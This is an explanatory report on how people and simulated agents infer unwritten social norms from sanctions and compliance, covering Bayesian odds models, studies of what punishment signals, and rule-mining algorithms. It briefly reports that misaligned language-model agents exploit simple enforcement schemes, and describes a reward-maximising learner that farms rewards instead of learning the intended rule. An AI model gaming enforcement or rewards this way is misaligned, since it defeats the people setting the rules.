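# Learning unwritten rules from observed sanctions and from observed compliance

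## What an unwritten rule is and what a newcomer can observe

Norm learning is the task of working out a group's unwritten rules by watching its members. People do it when they move abroad or start a new job, and researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to build programs to do it too. The evidence is mainly whom members punish and for what, and how members usually behave.

A newcomer can observe both compliance and sanctions in a foreign canteen. A rack for used trays stands at the far end of the room, with no sign to explain it. One diner carries a tray to the rack after eating. A second leaves a tray on the table, and a third tells the second off. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) used a scene much like this one to introduce their account of how people infer norms, then tested the account on people's judgments about a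 similar tray.

The first diner's walk is weak evidence of a rule. It took some effort, so the diner presumably had a reason for it, but someone who simply likes tidy tables would do the same. The second diner's tray is evidence against a rule, unless this diner broke one. The telling-off is more revealing, because somebody evidently thinks it wrong to leave a tray and minds enough to say so. It also makes it seem more likely that the second diner broke a rule. Still, the third diner might just be a cleaner who is tired after a long shift, and the complaint might not reflect a shared rule.

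Watching more strangers helps the newcomer because, as Tan and Ong explain, a norm constrains everyone in the same setting, whereas a desire belongs to one person. The newcomer can learn almost nothing about the fourth or fifth diner from the first diner's liking for tidiness, but a rule about trays would apply to all of them, so the newcomer can pool observations of what they do.

### Norms, obligations and prohibitions

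A norm is an unwritten rule of a group about what its members must or must not do. Some definitions, such as the one in *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also include rules about what is merely appropriate or allowed. An obligation is a norm that requires an act, such as returning one's tray, and a prohibition is one that forbids an act, such as smoking at the table. Compliance is behaviour that follows a norm, and violation is behaviour that breaks it.

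A sanction is a visible act of disapproval or punishment aimed at someone for what they did or failed to do. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, Cristina Bicchieri (2006) describes sanctions that range in severity from gossip to open censure and ostracism. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, also count mockery and exclusion from cooperation. Bicchieri adds that a group might not enforce a norm at all, so a newcomer who sees no sanctions can't conclude that there are no norms.

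A program needs a more exact definition. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, define a norm as a function that takes the history of an agent's behaviour and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. In their scheme, an obligation starts with a trigger and requires the agent to bring about a condition within a time limit. In the canteen, the trigger would be finishing the meal, the condition would be a tray on the rack, and the time limit would end when the diner left. A prohibition pairs an action with a forbidden effect. In the simulated orchard where they tested their agents, one prohibition is against moving onto ground that has apples on it and lies in someone else's territory.

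Oldenburg and Tan point out that one can rewrite an obligation as a prohibition, and the reverse, by negating the effect. "Return your tray" becomes "do not leave while your tray is on the table". In practice, though, an observer still needs to distinguish a rule with a deadline from a rule that applies at every moment. A diner chatting over an empty plate has not yet violated the tray norm, so the newcomer can't tell whether the diner will comply until they leave. If smoking is banned, the newcomer can count a violation as soon as someone lights a cigarette.

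### What people do and what they demand

"Norm" also commonly means what is normal. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, distinguished the two meanings. A descriptive norm is what most members of a group do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve of or demand. The newcomer wants to learn the injunctive norms. People copy common behaviour because whatever everyone does is probably sensible, but they follow injunctive norms because of the promise of social sanctions. Cialdini and colleagues warned that the two are easy to confuse because people typically do what they approve of. Observers do sometimes conclude that a behaviour is required because it is usual.

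One of their experiments shows how much people's behaviour can differ from what they approve of. The researchers watched 139 visitors return to their cars in a hospital garage, where each found a handbill under the windscreen wiper and no bin nearby. On some occasions the researchers had strewn the floor with wrappers and cigarette ends, and on others they had cleaned it. In the littered garage 41% of the drivers dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% in the clean one. Disapproval of littering was strong and widespread in the United States at the time, and the rubbish changed only the evidence of how people behaved in that garage. A newcomer who inferred from the dirty floor that the group accepted littering would have been wrong.

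Bicchieri defines norms by what people believe about one another. An empirical expectation is a belief that enough other people follow a rule. A normative expectation is a belief that enough other people expect one to follow it, typically because they think one ought to. A social norm exists when enough people know of a rule and prefer to follow it on condition that they hold both expectations. Some people must also believe that others might punish or reward them before they prefer to follow it. For a descriptive norm, the empirical expectation is sufficient. Bicchieri treats how many people are "enough" as an empirical question, and the answer may differ from norm to norm.

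The same behaviour can be optional in one group and enforced in another. In Bicchieri's example, "dress-down Friday" at an office is a fashion that anyone may ignore, while members of a street gang punish a colleague who breaks the dress code. Other regularities involve few or no expectations. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and would go on wearing them if everyone else stopped. Bicchieri calls this a collective habit and doesn't count it even as a descriptive norm. It does count under the broader definition from Cialdini and colleagues, which applies below.

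People in a canteen might all return their trays for several reasons. The rack might be beside the only exit, the diners might be copying each other, or they might all be afraid of causing a scene. Bicchieri goes further and argues that when nobody does something, we can't know whether a prohibition is the reason without finding out what people believe and expect. That seems right if an observer sees only behaviour, but it is too pessimistic if the observer also sees sanctions, because a telling-off is public evidence of what at least one person expects.

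### What is there to see

The newcomer in the canteen, whom it is convenient to call the observer, has four sorts of evidence to draw on.

- Acts: who returns a tray, who leaves one, and what nobody ever does.
- Sanctions: the telling-off, or a cold stare, or a group that stops making room at its table.
- Violations that go unpunished. What the observer actually sees is an act that drew no response. If there is a norm, then perhaps nobody noticed the violation or nobody could be bothered to object.
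- What people say, either among themselves or in answer to a question.

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell mention asking as one way to find out what a group allows. But people sometimes claim to support a norm in public and ignore it in private. The rest of this report compares acts and sanctions, which an observer can learn from without sharing a language with anybody.

Sanctions are often less clear than the one in the canteen. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, note that people tend to enforce norms through silence, avoidance or withdrawn cooperation, and that online communities often remove a post without explaining why. None of these responses identifies the rule that was broken. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, assume that an observer can at least recognise a sanction before knowing the norm behind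 it. This assumption is reasonable for shouting but less so for silence, which an outsider may not notice.

### Why a machine would need to learn this way

Writing the rules into the machine, or giving it a list on arrival, would be simpler, but it requires conditions that fail in an open system, which agents can join or leave at any time. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) lists these conditions: designers must fix the norms in advance, every newcomer must receive the complete set at once, and the membership must stay the same. Cranefield and colleagues add that members may lack the bandwidth to transmit every norm, may not share a vocabulary with the newcomer, or may lie.

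Human groups are harder still, because nobody has a full list of the rules. Wynn and colleagues argue that a group classes almost every kind of behaviour as acceptable or not, that its members rarely spell out the whole classification, and that it differs between groups. Many of the rules are also arbitrary, such as dress codes and greeting rituals. Researchers call these "silly rules", and an agent can't deduce them by asking what purpose they serve. Norms also change, sometimes quickly. *Social Norms* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of smoking in public without asking permission, which was once unremarkable and became unacceptable.

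*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a care robot on its first day in a care home. It has to find out where it can move without disturbing the residents, when it may change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. A language model has presumably read a good deal about care homes, which would help it with general good manners but not much with the queue in that particular common room.

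Work on such agents uses four terms from the theory of sequential decisions. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as who is sitting where and which tables have trays on them. An action is something the agent can do in that state. A reward is a number that measures how much the agent gains from a step. A policy is the agent's way of choosing, which assigns to each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions.

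NormGym is a simulated world of cafés and shops in which a newcomer agent must find out a hidden norm. At each step, the agent's reward is what it earns from its own task, minus a fixed penalty if the others sanction it. Li and colleagues left every forbidden move physically possible. An agent can discover a wall by bumping into it, but nothing physically stops a diner from walking away from a tray, so the newcomer can learn that this is forbidden only from how others behave.

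### Updating by odds

The observer now needs a way to turn what it sees into a degree of belief. Cranefield and colleagues use Bayes' theorem in its odds form. The odds of a norm are the probability that it exists divided by the probability of the alternative, which in their work is that there are no norms at all. Each observation changes the odds by one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

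The prior odds are the odds before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the norm exists than if it does not. The usual form of the theorem also divides by the overall probability of the observation, which the observer could calculate only by considering every possible set of rules. In the odds form, that term appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. This is useful because candidate norms overlap. If two corridors lead to the exit, a ban on the left one and a duty to take the right one have the same effect, so observation cannot distinguish them.

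Invented figures for the canteen illustrate the calculation. Suppose the observer starts with odds of 1/4 that a tray norm exists, a probability of 20%, and that 90% of diners return their trays where the norm exists and 30% where it does not. The first diner returns a tray, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3, and raises the odds to 3/4, a probability of about 43%. The second diner leaves a tray, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.7, or 1/7, and lowers the odds to 3/28, a probability of about 10%. With the third diner, the observer sees a telling-off over an abandoned tray. If that is ten times as likely with the norm as without it, the odds rise to 30/28, a probability of about 52%.

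An observation that is equally probable whether or not the norm exists has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it provides no evidence, however often it recurs. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the observations are independent of one another, given whether the norm exists. Ten diners who merely copied the first one should not count as ten independent observations.

How the observer uses the result depends on its purpose. Cranefield and colleagues wanted to find the best-supported candidates, so they gave every norm the same prior odds and did not worry about the exact value. An agent holding a tray has to decide what to do, so the actual probability matters. In one of Oldenburg and Tan's methods, the agent complies once a norm's probability passes a set threshold. In the canteen, the agent's decision would depend largely on the figure of ten for the telling-off, which depends on how often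 people in the room scold each other for reasons unrelated to trays.

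## What a punishment says about the rule behind it

The telling-off in the canteen came with an invented likelihood ratio of ten. An observer has to get that number from somewhere, and Cranefield and colleagues build it from three probabilities, each of which they take to be the same throughout the group:

- b, the background punishment rate, is the chance that an agent draws a punishment after any given step for a reason unconnected with any norm, such as malice or the punisher's private values.
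- v is the chance that somebody sees a violation.
- s is the chance that whoever sees it sanctions it.

A ratio of ten would suit a canteen with a background rate of 5%, where people sanction a little under half of all violations.

### The four cases

Take one candidate norm. Each thing an agent does either breaks it or doesn't, and a sanction either follows or doesn't. If the norm exists, the chances of a sanction and of no sanction are:

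| | A sanction follows | No sanction follows |
|---|---|---|
| The act breaks the norm | b + (1 − b)vs | (1 − b)(1 − vs) |
| The act does not break the norm | b | 1 − b |

A sanction can follow a violation in two ways. Somebody may punish the agent for an unrelated reason, with probability b. If that doesn't happen, somebody may see the violation and sanction it, with probability vs. An agent who follows the norm can only be punished for an unrelated reason.

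If the group has no norms, nothing counts as a violation and the bottom row applies to every act. The likelihood ratios follow by division:

- punished violation: 1 + (1 − b)vs/b
- unpunished violation: 1 − vs
- compliant act, punished or not: 1

The observer multiplies these ratios over every step it watches.

In their experiments, Cranefield and colleagues set b at 0.01 and both v and s at 0.99. The probability that a violation draws a sanction is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9801, or about 0.98, if the norm exists and 0.01 if it does not, a ratio of about 98. They used prior odds of 1/2, so a single punished violation raises the observer's odds that the norm exists to 49, a probability of 98%. An unpunished violation has a ratio of about 0.02 and lowers the odds from 1/2 to about 1/100. Seeing one of each roughly doubles the odds.

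The background rate of random scolding does not appear in the ratio for an unpunished violation. The more reliably the group enforces its norms, the more such a violation counts against the norm in question.

Unpunished violations also help the observer work out which norm a sanction was for. Cranefield and colleagues represent every sanction by the same symbol, so the observer can't tell from the sanction alone which norm it enforced, or whether it enforced one at all. Suppose the diner who left a tray was also wearing a hat and went out by the side door. The telling-off multiplies the odds of a norm against each of these by 98, and the observer can separate them only by watching other people. If someone else wears a hat and nobody objects, the odds of a hat norm fall by a factor of fifty. This works only if sanctions come promptly, as Cranefield and colleagues assume. If people wait until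 the next day to shun the diner, the observer will attribute the shunning to whatever the diner has just done.

Because the ratio is exactly 1 for compliant acts, an observer who looks only at sanctions learns nothing from compliance. If a hundred diners return their trays and none is scolded, the odds that the norm exists don't change, because each diner had a 1% chance of a scolding with or without the norm. Cranefield and colleagues therefore paired the sanction model with a second likelihood, which they calculate from the routes that agents choose.

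### Loose enforcement

Few human groups enforce their norms as reliably as those simulated agents. Suppose instead that the background rate is 0.1 and that people punish 20% of violations. An act that the norm would prohibit then draws a sanction with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 if the norm exists and 0.1 if it does not.

| | Strict enforcement | Loose enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Background punishment rate | 0.01 | 0.1 |
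| Share of violations that people see and sanction | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| Ratio for a punished violation | 98 | 2.8 |
| Ratio for an unpunished violation | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Ratio for a compliant act | 1 | 1 |

One punished violation now raises the observer's odds from 0.5 to 1.4, a probability of only 58%. An unpunished violation also lowers the odds by less, so it takes between four and five of them to cancel one punishment.

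An observer who gets these settings wrong can be badly wrong about whether a norm exists. In the loosely policed group, three sanctions for ten violations is about what one would expect if the norm exists. With the right settings, the combined ratio is 2.8³ × 0.8⁷, or about 4.6, which is modest support for the norm. With the strict settings, the same ten events have a combined ratio of about one in a million. The observer would be practically certain that there was no norm, because it expected the group to punish nearly every violation and seven went unpunished.

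It would be safer to assume patchy enforcement, or to estimate the rates from experience. But the background rate is hard to estimate, because the observer has to count punishments of people who broke no norm, and it can't identify those people until it knows the norms.

### Inferring the punisher's motives

A single background rate also treats all punishers alike. But the second diner's old enemy is more likely than a stranger to start an unprovoked row, and an observer might know about the feud or guess it from the row. Radkani and Saxe (2023), in *What people learn from punishment*, proposed that people who watch a punishment work out at the same time how wrong the act was and what the punisher wanted. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) developed the idea in a larger study with the same main title.

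Their model starts with an authority choosing among responses, such as doing nothing, punishing mildly or punishing harshly. Leaving out two scaling constants, the value of a response p to the authority is:

value(p) = α_target × U_target(p) + α_justice × U_justice(p) + α_self × U_self(p)

U_target is the effect on the person punished. It is zero if the authority does nothing and more negative for harsher punishments. U_self is what the authority gains or loses from its response. U_justice is highest when the harm to the target matches the wrongness of the act, and it falls as the punishment becomes too lenient or too harsh. The α weights represent the authority's motives. For instance, a negative α_target means the authority wants to hurt this person. The authority picks each response with probability proportional to exp(β × value(p)), where β sets how reliably it picks the best option.

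The observer then runs this backwards with Bayes' theorem:

P(wrongness, motives | p) ∝ P(p | wrongness, motives) × P(wrongness, motives)

A single punishment changes the observer's beliefs about all the unknowns at once. If spite would explain the punishment well, the observer has less reason to think the act was wrong.

To test this, Radkani and colleagues invented societies about which participants could have no prior opinions. In one story, an authority catches a villager "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of the villager's "jats". In the first study, 358 adults in the United States read six such stories. Some stories said that the authority cared about justice or did not particularly care about it, others said that the act was harmful or harmless, and some gave no background. Participants rated how wrong the act was and what the authority's motives were before they learned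 the authority's response, and again for each of the three possible responses.

Participants who knew nothing about the act and believed the authority was just rated the act about 1.3 points more wrong on a seven-point scale if the authority punished it than if the authority did nothing. They rated it 0.6 points more wrong after harsh punishment than after mild punishment. When the authority cared little about justice, the gap in ratings between punishment and inaction shrank by about 0.6 points. Participants who already believed the act was harmless changed their view of it less, and instead concluded that a punishing authority was biased against the villager and less just.

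In Radkani and Saxe's earlier experiment, with 100 adults, participants also treated the absence of punishment as evidence. The more legitimate they thought the authority was, the more they lowered their ratings of an act's wrongness when the authority didn't punish it. This agrees with the ratio of 1 − vs for an unpunished violation, if trusting the authority means expecting it to punish what deserves punishment.

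A second study, with 535 participants, varied whether the authority was the villager's ally or competitor. Participants learned more about wrongness when an ally punished or a competitor did not, although the effect was only marginal when the story also described the authority as just. In the simpler model, this means the background rate is lower between allies than between competitors.

Radkani and colleagues set the model's constants using the first study, then used them to predict how ratings would change in the next two. For wrongness, the predictions correlated with people's changes at 0.87, compared with 0.70 for a regression that used only the harm done to the villager. So severity alone predicts the changes fairly well, but including the punisher's motives improves the predictions.

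These findings may not apply to the canteen, because the participants were all English speakers in the United States, they reported beliefs about imaginary places, and the punishers were authorities, whereas diners are equals. A program that copied the model would also need to perceive much more than whether a sanction occurred, since it would have to judge how much each punishment hurts and how much it burdens the punisher.

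### How a harsh punishment can weaken belief in a rule

If people infer motives, a punishment can sometimes make an observer less sure of the rule. Some invented figures show how. Suppose the observer thinks there is an 80% chance that the diner who does the scolding is fair-minded and a 20% chance that they hold a grudge against the person with the tray. When that person leaves a tray, the chances of each response are:

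| | Fair-minded, norm exists | Fair-minded, no norm | Grudge, norm or no norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild telling-off | 60% | 2% | 20% |
| Furious public scene | 2% | 0% | 30% |

A mild telling-off has a probability of 0.52 if the norm exists and 0.056 if it doesn't, a ratio of about 9.3. This raises the observer's belief in the norm from 20% to 70%. The next day the same person leaves another tray, and the same diner makes a furious scene. The two events together have a ratio of only 1.8, so the observer's belief drops to 31%. The scene makes a grudge the more likely explanation of both events, so the first telling-off loses most of its value as evidence. On its own, the scene would have raised belief in the norm slightly, with a ratio of about 1.3.

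In experiments by Radkani and colleagues, participants sometimes learned very little from a punishment, but they never concluded from it that the act was right. The researchers think observers would draw that conclusion only if they already believed that the authority gains by suppressing right actions.

Radkani and Saxe describe some evidence of a reversal outside their experiments, from a 2005 study by Depoorter and Vanneste of young adults and music file sharing. Participants who had never shared files judged file sharing more unethical when they learned of more severe sanctions, while those who had shared files judged it less unethical. The file sharers may have concluded that the record industry was acting out of greed, or they may have been defending their own conduct, which a newly arrived observer would have no need to do.

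Repeated punishments do not necessarily bring observers to agree about whether an act is wrong. In a fourth study, participants read that an authority had harshly punished daxing on four consecutive days. Those who started out uncertain about daxing but trusting the authority ended up agreeing with those who had thought it wrong from the start. Participants who initially believed it harmless still differed from the others by 2 points on the seven-point scale, and they now also disagreed with them, by about 1.7 points, over whether the authority was just. An observer who is already convinced that an act is harmless could therefore see it punished repeatedly and mostly learn to distrust the punisher.

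### Punishment as communication

Punishers may also be trying to teach. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked whether people punish to deter a learner from an act or to signal that it is wrong. The two uses are hard to tell apart when there is only one choice to make, but the difference shows in longer tasks.

In an example from Ho and colleagues, an owner wants a dog to follow a path to the house and stay off the flowerbeds, and gives it a biscuit for every step in the right direction. A dog that takes each biscuit to mean "that was correct" learns the route, but one that maximises biscuits learns to walk back down the path to earn the same biscuits again, and never goes indoors. They call this a positive reward cycle. An owner who expected the dog to maximise biscuits would prevent the cycle by rewarding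 only arrival, or by punishing backward steps enough to cancel the gain.

Ho and colleagues wrote down a model of each learner. The reward maximiser adds up the feedback it expects now and, with a discount, later. The other learner, like the observer in the canteen, treats feedback as evidence:

P(target behaviour | history) ∝ P(target behaviour) × the product, over all steps, of P(feedback | situation, action, target behaviour)

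Ho and colleagues report that people who taught virtual dogs and learning algorithms in three sets of experiments had a strong bias towards using feedback as a signal. If that holds for punishment in general, a newcomer who only tries to minimise penalties misses the information its teachers meant to convey, and may find a way to avoid the penalties without following the rule.

The size of a penalty is a poor guide to its value as evidence. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one, as long as it communicates, so a raised eyebrow might teach as much as a fine. In *Crime Because Punishment*, four experiments with 890 people also suggest that people take punishment as a signal of harm and use it in making moral judgements.

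However, the participants in the dog experiments were told to teach a pupil. The diner who tells someone off over a tray may want revenge, or just some peace, and an observer that treats every outburst as a lesson in effect assumes a background rate of zero. Punishers may also be thinking of their audience. In *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe model people who consider how their choice will affect observers' opinions of them. Some of a public punishment's severity could then be for the sake of the punisher's reputation.

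### People punished for cooperating

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008) that it is not safe to assume the background rate is small or that its punishments fall on people at random. They ran the same public goods game with 16 groups of participants around the world. Players in this type of game decide how much money to put into a common pot that benefits everyone, and can then pay to punish one another. In some places participants punished almost only low contributors, but in others they punished high contributors as much as low ones, sometimes enough to cancel the usual benefit of punishment for cooperation.

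After a few rounds of seeing generous contributors punished, an observer using the four-case table would wrongly become confident that the group forbids generosity. Each such punishment has a ratio of 1 for the norm "contribute to the pot", so it doesn't change the observer's belief in that norm. But on the strict settings, it has a ratio of 98 for the candidate prohibition "do not give more than the others".

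Whether that conclusion is wrong depends on why people punished. Some may have been retaliating against players they suspected of punishing them earlier. In that case, the observer could improve its estimates by letting the background rate depend on who has recently punished whom. But a group might also dislike members who make the rest look mean, and then there would be a real norm to learn. The observer can't easily tell which explanation is right from sanctions alone.

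Prior beliefs can help a learner recognize biased punishment. In the study by Radkani and colleagues, participants who knew that daxing was harmless attributed its punishment to bias. A newcomer without such knowledge is more easily misled, and a background rate measured in one society may be far from the rate in another. Groups of artificial agents have a similar problem. Work from 2026 on language-model agents found that misaligned agents exploit simple enforcement schemes to gain an advantage over competitors.

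### A fine read as a price

Punishment can also change the norm that the observer is trying to learn. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a study of ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. When six of the centres introduced a small fine for lateness, more parents came late, and the number did not fall back after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have taken the fine as the price of extra childcare, which they could buy without feeling guilty.

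An observer who counts every payment as a sanction may mistake a price for a punishment. A parent who comes late and pays a fine might have broken a norm or bought a service. The payment is nearly certain in both cases, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. A teacher's frown would be better evidence that the parent broke a norm. The observer also needs to know when the fine began, because records of lateness from before and after it may reflect different norms.

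Gneezy and Rustichini offered another explanation. Before the fine, parents could not be sure how the centre would react to repeated lateness. They learned from the fine that the worst they faced was a small charge. On this account, lateness might have been just as unwelcome as before, and a much larger fine could have reduced it.

*Norm-Signalling Punishment* (Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue, 2022), later published in a journal as *The motive matters* (2024), tested whether it matters who stands to gain from a penalty. Player B chooses between a communal project, which pays all three players £8 each, and an exclusive project, which pays B and one other player £12 each and the third player £6. Before B chooses, player A can attach a fee to the exclusive project that takes £2 from each of the two players who would earn £12. B still earns more from the exclusive project with the fee, so the fee can change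 B's mind only through what it conveys or how it feels.

In one version, A was the player left out, so A would gain if the fee worked. In the other, C was left out, and A would lose money by discouraging the exclusive project. B's payoffs were the same in both versions.

Before assigning participants the role of C, Nosenzo and colleagues asked them to guess how appropriate most people thought each choice was. The gap between the ratings of the communal and exclusive projects, on a five-point scale, measured the stigma attached to the exclusive one. In the self-serving version, the gap fell from 1.76 points without the fee to 0.62 with it. In the version where the fee protected C, the gap rose from 1.11 to 1.41 with the fee.

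Behaviour mostly followed the same pattern. The fee that protected C raised the share of B players who chose the communal project from 39% to 55%, while the self-serving fee left it at about 47%. In the self-serving version, 13% of B players chose the communal project only when there was no fee, the opposite of the fee's purpose, compared with 4% in the version that protected C.

This is more direct evidence than the daxing experiments that a penalty can lower belief in a norm, because Nosenzo and colleagues measured what people thought others approved of. It also partly answers the day-care result, since it suggests that fines need not erode a norm and may strengthen it when the punisher gains nothing. But the exclusive project gave the three players more money in total, so a self-serving fee may have looked like an attempt to block a good outcome. The effect could be weaker where the act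 does more harm than good. The fee was also a standing threat, set before B did anything, and people may interpret a telling-off after the act differently.

An observer should record who benefits from a sanction. If the third diner collects a deposit on every abandoned tray, the observer should give the telling-off a lower likelihood ratio than the same words from a passer-by with nothing to gain.

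### Learning the reason behind a series of punishments

Everything so far concerns whether a particular act is against the rules. An observer that worked out why people punish could also predict their reactions to acts it had never seen. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning of others' preferences*, a study in the journal eLife, examined whether people make such inferences.

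The experiments used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so it punishes the proposer at a cost to the punisher. People often reject offers that short-change them but seldom reject offers that favour them. In the first experiment, 200 participants accepted or rejected offers for themselves. They then decided on behalf of another player, the "Teacher", and learned after each decision what the Teacher would have preferred. For half of the participants, the Teacher wanted to reject only splits that were unfair to the Teacher, while for the other half the Teacher also wanted to reject splits that were too generous. Participants then chose for themselves again.

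Participants with the stricter Teacher became more willing to reject offers that favoured them. Their rejection rate rose by 15 percentage points more than the other half's for offers that gave them 90 cents out of a dollar, and by 10 points more for offers of 70 cents.

The researchers compared several accounts of how participants learned. In the simplest, a learner stores a separate value for accepting and rejecting each type of offer. In the account that fitted best, the learner estimates two traits of the Teacher, "envy" (a dislike of getting less than the other player) and "guilt" (a dislike of getting more). This follows a standard economic model of fairness, in which the value of a favourable split is one's own share minus a guilt weight times the difference between the shares. A Teacher who rejects a 70:30 split in their own favour must have a guilt weight above 70/40, or 1.75. Rejecting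 90:10 requires only a weight above 90/80, or about 1.1. So a learner who has inferred the Teacher's guilt from the milder case can predict that the Teacher will reject the more extreme split too.

In the second experiment, the researchers withheld all feedback on the extreme offers. Participants with the stricter Teacher still became more likely to reject the 90-cent offers, by 12 percentage points relative to the other participants. Someone who learned about each type of offer separately would have had no reason to change.

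An observer in the canteen could gain a lot from the same ability. If it works out that diners object to anything that makes work for the cleaners, it can predict that they will object to spilt soup before anyone spills any. Cranefield and colleagues score candidate norms that are each tied to particular places on a map, so their observer learns nothing general about other places from a sanction in one.

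The journal judged the evidence for this "incomplete", mainly because guilt might also explain the difference between the two groups. Participants who watched a Teacher happily accept generous offers may have felt less guilty about doing the same. The researchers accept that a control group with an indifferent Teacher, or with no feedback, would help to settle this. Participants also had only one Teacher, so they learned one person's preferences. To treat those preferences as a norm, an observer would need to see other people punishing for the same reason.

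## Simulated agents that learn rules from punishments

An observer can use likelihood ratios to judge how strongly a sanction supports a candidate norm, but must first have a candidate. In the canteen, the second diner ate, chatted and left a tray on the table before being told off. The diner also didn't wipe the table, say goodbye or do countless other things. Any of these acts or omissions could have been the offence, and a newcomer has no list of the likely ones.

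Some simulated agents find candidate rules by searching their memories for events that tend to come before sanctions. Others train a neural network to predict which scenes will end in a sanction.

### Searching for the act before the sanction

Savarimuthu and colleagues used the search method in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*. Their agents wander around a simulated park, where they can move, eat and drop litter. A few of them dislike litter and shout or shake their heads at anyone who drops it. The observer recognises shouts and head-shakes as sanctions but doesn't know what they are for. It works in four steps:

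1. Record what everyone nearby does, and keep the record for a set time, such as the last 20 steps of the simulation.
2. For each sanction, cut out the last few things that the punished agent did. With a window of three events, an episode might be "eat, litter, move".
3. Count how many episodes contain each act and each run of consecutive acts, and keep those whose share reaches a chosen threshold.
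4. Ask a nearby agent whether each remaining candidate is a norm.

The counting in step 3 is a form of association rule mining, which finds patterns in databases, for example that people who buy nappies often also buy beer. The algorithm saves work by building longer runs only from acts that have already passed the threshold. It also allows an act to repeat within a run, because a group might tolerate one piece of litter but punish two.

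Savarimuthu and colleagues give an example with ten episodes. Three are "eat, litter, eat", two are "litter, eat, litter", two are "move, eat, litter", two are "eat, litter, move" and one is "eat, eat, litter".

| Acts before the sanction | Share of episodes | Thresholds at which the observer keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| eat | 100% | 25%, 50%, 100% |
| litter | 100% | 25%, 50%, 100% |
| eat, litter | 100% | 25%, 50%, 100% |
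| litter, eat | 50% | 25%, 50% |
| move | 40% | 25% |
| eat, litter, eat | 30% | 25% |

Even the strictest threshold doesn't rule out a ban on eating, because these agents all ate shortly before or after they littered. The observer looks only at episodes that ended in a sanction, so it can't learn how often agents who eat are punished. Many agents in the park eat without littering and aren't punished. The Bayesian observer of Cranefield and colleagues would count each of those meals as evidence against a ban on eating, but the mining algorithm ignores them and relies on step 4.

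Savarimuthu and colleagues object to having the observer ask for all the norms on arrival, even though it ends up asking questions later, because the list could be long and mostly irrelevant and a stranger might lie. An observer with a few candidate norms can ask a more precise question, although the stranger can lie about that too. The researchers suggest that, instead of asking, an agent could break the suspected rule on purpose and see what happens.

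In the main experiment, 50 of the 100 agents never littered, 46 littered, and four did not litter and punished agents that did. The agents looked for norms every five steps, with a window of three events. One agent found seven candidate norms at a threshold of 25% and three at 100% ("eat", "litter" and "eat, litter"). It took 91 steps in a sample run for every agent to learn the norm when agents could check candidates only with the four punishers, but seven steps when they could ask any agent that already held the norm.

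The faster method is risky because agents who have only heard of a norm can confirm it to others. If an agent lied to confirm a false candidate norm, that norm could spread as quickly as a real one. It is also debatable whether the park had a norm, since only four of the 100 agents objected to litter. If there was none, their shouting was only background punishment. Savarimuthu and colleagues see such agents as proposing a norm that the group may then adopt.

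The algorithm also lets agents drop norms. In a second experiment, 50 agents moved among four parks, with two punishers who objected to litter and two who objected to eating. One park lost its last punisher at about step 463, and by step 560 no agent there held either norm. Some agents who knew the norms had left, and others had checked again, seen no sanctions and deleted the norms. But as the researchers point out, sanctions also stop when everybody complies. An agent that deletes a norm for that reason may have to relearn it by being sanctioned. More agents held a park's norm when they remembered the norms of parks they had left, because they could ask about those norms as soon as they returned. On average, 77% of agents in a park held its norm, compared with 47% when agents forgot the norms of parks they had left.

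Agents benefited somewhat from learning the rule itself instead of just reacting to punishments. In another experiment, agents could choose between a park with punishers and one without, and gradually moved to whichever they found more satisfying. The litterers ended up in the park without punishers, and the others in the park with them. When the agents could also infer norms, they sorted themselves about 100 steps sooner.

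### Searching for the act that never happened

Savarimuthu and colleagues also developed an algorithm for obligations, which they tested in a simulated restaurant. A customer arrives, orders, eats, pays and leaves, and a waiter starts shouting. The offence is the customer's failure to tip, not any of these five acts. An observer using the prohibition algorithm would find that paying comes before every sanction and might suspect that the restaurant forbids payment.

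Obligations are harder to find because the offence doesn't appear anywhere in the punished episode, and there is no end to the things a customer doesn't do. The observer therefore has to compare punished customers with unpunished ones:

1. Divide the record into episodes, each covering one customer's dealings with one waiter.
2. Separate the episodes that contain a sanction from those that don't.
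3. Mine the punished episodes for common sequences, such as "pay, depart".
4. Find the unpunished episodes that contain the same sequence, with or without other acts in between, and mine those for longer sequences that most of them share.
5. Ask another agent about the candidates.

The researchers' example has six unpunished episodes. In the only two that include both payment and departure, the customer tipped in between. The observer compares "pay, tip, depart" with "pay, depart" and infers that customers must tip after paying.

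This works well if most unpunished customers have complied. If the waiters let many non-tippers go, the unpunished episodes will include many customers who paid and left without tipping, so the observer will have to lower its threshold and accept more false candidates. Harmless habits can also mislead the observer. If the customers who tip also tend to fold their napkins, folding will be missing from the punished episodes and common in the unpunished ones, just as tipping is.

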